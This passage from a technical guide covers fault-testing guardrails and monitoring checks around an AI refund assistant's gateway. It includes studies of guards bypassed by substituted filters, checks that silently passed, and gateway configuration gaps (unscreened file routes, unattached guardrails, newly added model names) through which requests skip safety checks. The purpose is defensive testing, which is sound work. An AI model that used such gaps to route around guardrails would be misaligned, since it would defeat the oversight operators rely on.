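| Full disk | No payment, because the gateway can't store the intent | The payment stands, and the gateway stops accepting requests and raises an alarm |

For the last column, the fake payment service should pay and then fail in some runs, and fail without paying in others, because the gateway can't distinguish the two cases. The customer may receive $0 or $40, but never $80.

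Killing the process at random moments rarely hits the dangerous ones. If a turn lasts two seconds and 2 ms pass between the payment and the terminal record, a random kill lands in that gap about once in 1,000 attempts. A better test pauses the program at a chosen line and kills it there.

Malformed verdicts need more than one test. Truncated JSON usually raises an exception when the gateway parses it, so testing with it mostly repeats the exception test. A valid but empty reply is more dangerous. *Guardrails as Scapegoats* (2026) tests agents with such tool results, which arrive with the success code 200 and raise no exception. *AgentCheck* (2026), a test bench for agents, requires an agent to treat a silent empty reply "as absence, not negative result". A gateway should likewise treat an empty reply from a check as a missing verdict rather than a pass.

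Several published test tools inject faults, but mainly into tools and model providers, so a shop would have to add its own faults to the checks. *Guardrails as Infrastructure* (2026) includes "partial writes", in which a tool does part of its work and then returns an error. Its "harsh" profile makes 10% of calls time out by default, and a fixed seed makes the run repeatable. *ContinuityBench* (2026), which tests switching providers mid-conversation, fixes in advance which turn of each of its 150 conversations will fail. A fixed plan suits the grid better. If each of six steps fails at random 10% of the time, 47% of turns contain at least one fault, and when a turn contains several, it is hard to tell which one caused the result.

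An injected fault may also have no visible effect. *Beyond Fixed Fault Models* (2026) injected faults into OpenStack, a system for running cloud servers. Faults written by a language model took effect in 77 of 79 runs, but 44 runs showed a failure. Faults from a rule-based tool took effect in 39 of 43 runs, and 21 runs showed a failure. In the other runs, an exception handler may have caught the error, or the fault may have changed something the test didn't exercise. Each test in the grid should therefore confirm that the fault occurred, that no forbidden effect followed, and that the log has the expected status.

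### When a service can't tell whether a call has finished

*AiFlow* (Zhang, 2026) tests a service that stops accepting requests when it can't confirm that a call has ended. AiFlow updates parts of a model service while it runs. In the main test workflow, a filter removes the model's reasoning from its answer, a web endpoint validates the result, and then an audit task runs. A guard limits how many requests the filter handles at once. The guard doesn't examine content, but a faulty update can bypass it just as it could bypass a content check.

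Zhang injected two faults, separately and together. One was a new filter that gave the same output without the guard, and the other was an audit that kept running past its time limit. AiFlow has a construction check, which confirms that the filter it examined is the one it runs, and a completion check, which confirms that a call's work has ended. Each of the three scenarios ran three times:

| Checks switched on | Faults contained |
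|---|---|
| None | 0 of 9 |
| Construction only | 6 of 9 |
| Completion only | 6 of 9 |
| Both | 9 of 9 |

A fault counted as contained if no request bypassed the guard and no new version took over while the old audit was running. With only the completion check, all three substituted filters passed the endpoint's validation because their output was correct. Comparing outputs can't reveal a missing guard, so a test has to check directly whether the guard ran.

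In a second experiment, Zhang made twelve calls to a small Qwen model running on Ollama, a program for running models locally:

| Case | Calls | Calls that returned a result to the caller | Admission afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long answer | 3 | 3 | Open |
| The reader stops after eight records of the stream | 3 | 0 | Closed |
| The audit runs past its time limit | 3 | 0 | Closed |
| Normal call to a fresh version | 3 | 3 | Open |

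In the audit case, the test let the audit finish after all three callers had received the answer "uncertain". All three results then arrived inside the service, so "failed" would have been the wrong answer. Admission stayed closed during the cleanup. When the reader stopped early, the service closed its own end of the connection but couldn't tell whether Ollama was still generating text.

In eight further observations, the pipeline treated clean failures differently from uncertain ones. Admission stayed open in the two where the error clearly belonged to the call and all the call's work had ended. It closed in the other six, where a normal result arrived after a timeout, an error arrived after an interruption, or an error arrived while some work was still running.

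These are small tests of simple workflows in a single Java process, and Zhang designed both the system and the tests. AiFlow can also miss work that a step starts in the background. In six tests, a step handed work to a background thread without waiting for it, and AiFlow discarded the old version while the thread was still running.

The refund gateway shouldn't follow the rule of closing admission after every unknown outcome. If one payment in 1,000 times out and the shop pays 100 refunds an hour, the gateway would close about every ten hours. When only order 1182 is affected, the gateway can just leave that order "pending", because the reservation already prevents a second payment. Closing admission makes more sense when a fault affects every request, such as a full audit disk.

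### Sixty-seven checks that checked nothing

A test can fail open too. *When Errors Become Narratives* (Wu, 2026) describes eight weeks of problems in a personal assistant that runs about 40 scheduled jobs and sends the results to its owner by chat. The assistant had 4,286 unit tests and 827 automatic checks on its own code and configuration. Like guardrails on prompts, those checks examine something and return a pass or a failure.

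For months, 67 of the checks did nothing. The program that ran them read each check's code from one field of a configuration file, but the code for these 67 was in a field with a different name. The program therefore ran an empty string, which raised no error and counted as a pass.

Wu found the problem by testing checks with deliberate violations. Before relying on a new check, the operator introduces the violation it should catch, confirms that the check fails, and then undoes the change. One new check still passed with the violation in place, which exposed the other empty checks.

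An earlier bug resembled the first version of the refund code. The summary counted only checks with the status "fail", so it left out checks that had crashed, which had the status "error". The audit then printed "all invariants hold" even though some of its checks no longer worked.

The assistant had 22 documented incidents that went unnoticed for between 13 hours and 60 days. People reading the assistant's messages discovered about 70% of the silent failures. Wu also reviewed 15 incidents and found that the existing checks had fully prevented none of them, while checks added afterwards would block 13 from recurring. In 12 of the 15, nobody had anticipated that kind of problem. The fault grid also covers only problems that someone has anticipated, so a test should be added to it for each new incident.

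Alarms need testing too, so a fault test should end by confirming that a person received the alert. When the assistant's gateway was down for nine hours, a quiet-hours filter muted the alerts, another monitor only logged a warning, and a restart script reported success without checking whether the gateway worked.

The study covers one system on one computer. The system's operator and Claude, the AI model that helped build it, classified the incidents themselves, and Claude also drafted the paper. The collection includes only failures that the automatic monitoring missed, so the 70% figure doesn't show how well tests work in general. The 67 empty checks are firmer evidence, since anyone can verify them in the public code.

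The same sabotage works on the refund tests:

| Sabotage | Test that should now fail |
|---|---|
| Change `cleared = False` to `cleared = True` | The check on the refund call times out |
| Write the refund's intent record after the payment | The process dies just after the payment |
| Use a new idempotency key for every attempt | The payment service pays and then times out |

If a test still passes, it isn't testing what its name suggests.

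### Gaps that raise no error

Deliberately breaking a check can't reveal requests that bypass it, because the broken check doesn't affect them. API7's documentation for AISIX describes such gaps more openly than most.

A fail-closed guardrail doesn't cover the unscreened file routes, even when it is attached to the whole environment. Requests through these routes leave the guardrail evidence fields in the usage records empty, so a search for blocked or bypassed checks won't find them. If the refund assistant accepts photos of damaged parcels this way, the shop has to screen the photos before they reach the gateway.

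AISIX accepts an unattached guardrail as a valid configuration, although the guardrail inspects nothing. A guardrail can become unattached when somebody deletes the model or team it was attached to, and guardrails created through the administration API start out unattached. The dashboard labels them "Not attached", but the gateway logs only one warning.

Calls to a newly added model name can skip a guardrail, just as calls through a model group can. A guardrail on `openai/*` covers `openai/gpt-4o` until somebody adds that model under its exact name. After that, only guardrails attached to the new entry apply. A guardrail attached to a model never inspects calls to tool servers, so one on the assistant's model won't check the refund call.

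A correct configuration can therefore stop working after a change elsewhere. A script can catch this by sending harmless content that each guardrail should block, such as a test card number, through every route and under every model name. With eight routes and five names, that is 40 short requests per guardrail, few enough to repeat after every configuration change. The script should take the names from the gateway's current configuration, since a list kept by hand would probably omit the newest model. Any request that gets through is either a known gap, such as file uploads, or a new one.

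### What to measure in production

Faults also arise between tests, so operators need to watch live traffic. The most important measure is the share of requests for which a required check returned no verdict. Subtracting the number of verdicts from the number of requests is safer than counting errors, which gives too low a figure because a check that never runs produces no errors. If the gateway handled 10,000 refund calls and the log has 9,940 verdicts, 60 calls (0.6%) had none. If the log shows a timeout or crash for 45 of those, the check may never have run on the other 15. The count also has to include replies that Azure or Google let through unfiltered.

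Envoy has separate counters for requests that the authorization service allowed, requests the service denied, errors, requests that Envoy let through despite an error, and requests for which an operator had disabled the check. The last counter can reveal a route that somebody exempted from the check for a test and never restored.

The success rate could also look normal while a check hangs and callers give up waiting. According to API7's *Metrics Reference*, AISIX has a separate counter for callers who disconnect before the response begins, and leaves them out of its other request counters.

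Operators should count blocks caused by errors separately from blocks caused by policy. NVIDIA's NeMo Guardrails has one counter for requests that a guardrail blocked and another, broken down by exception type, for requests that ended in an error. According to NVIDIA's *Metric Reference*, a request rejected because the queue is full is recorded as both an error and a rejection, so adding the error and rejection counts would include it twice.

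AISIX records the result "blocked" both for policy blocks and for blocks caused by a failed check, and uses a second label, `error_type`, for the cause. According to API7's guardrail documentation, this label identifies the failure when a fail-closed check can't answer. But the *Metrics Reference* says the label is set only when a check fails open, which would make an outage look like a policy block. An operator can find out which is correct by making a fail-closed check time out and looking at the label.

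The main measures for the audit log are the number of unclosed intent records and the age of the oldest. A few open intents are normal while payments are in progress, but one that stays open for an hour suggests that recovery isn't working. Operators should count the records in the store itself, because a record can get lost before it reaches the store. AISIX counts the usage events that its queue doesn't accept, but that count doesn't include events that disappear after the queue has accepted them.

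The time from a fault to closed admission ends when the last gateway process stops accepting the affected requests. Operators have to measure it in a drill, because they usually don't know exactly when a fault in production began. Suppose a checking service stops answering, the deadline is five seconds and 100 turns arrive each second. The gateway accepts about 500 turns before the first timeout. If the check fails open, every refund among those turns can go out unchecked. If it fails closed, none do, though some customers may already have read that a refund is on its way.
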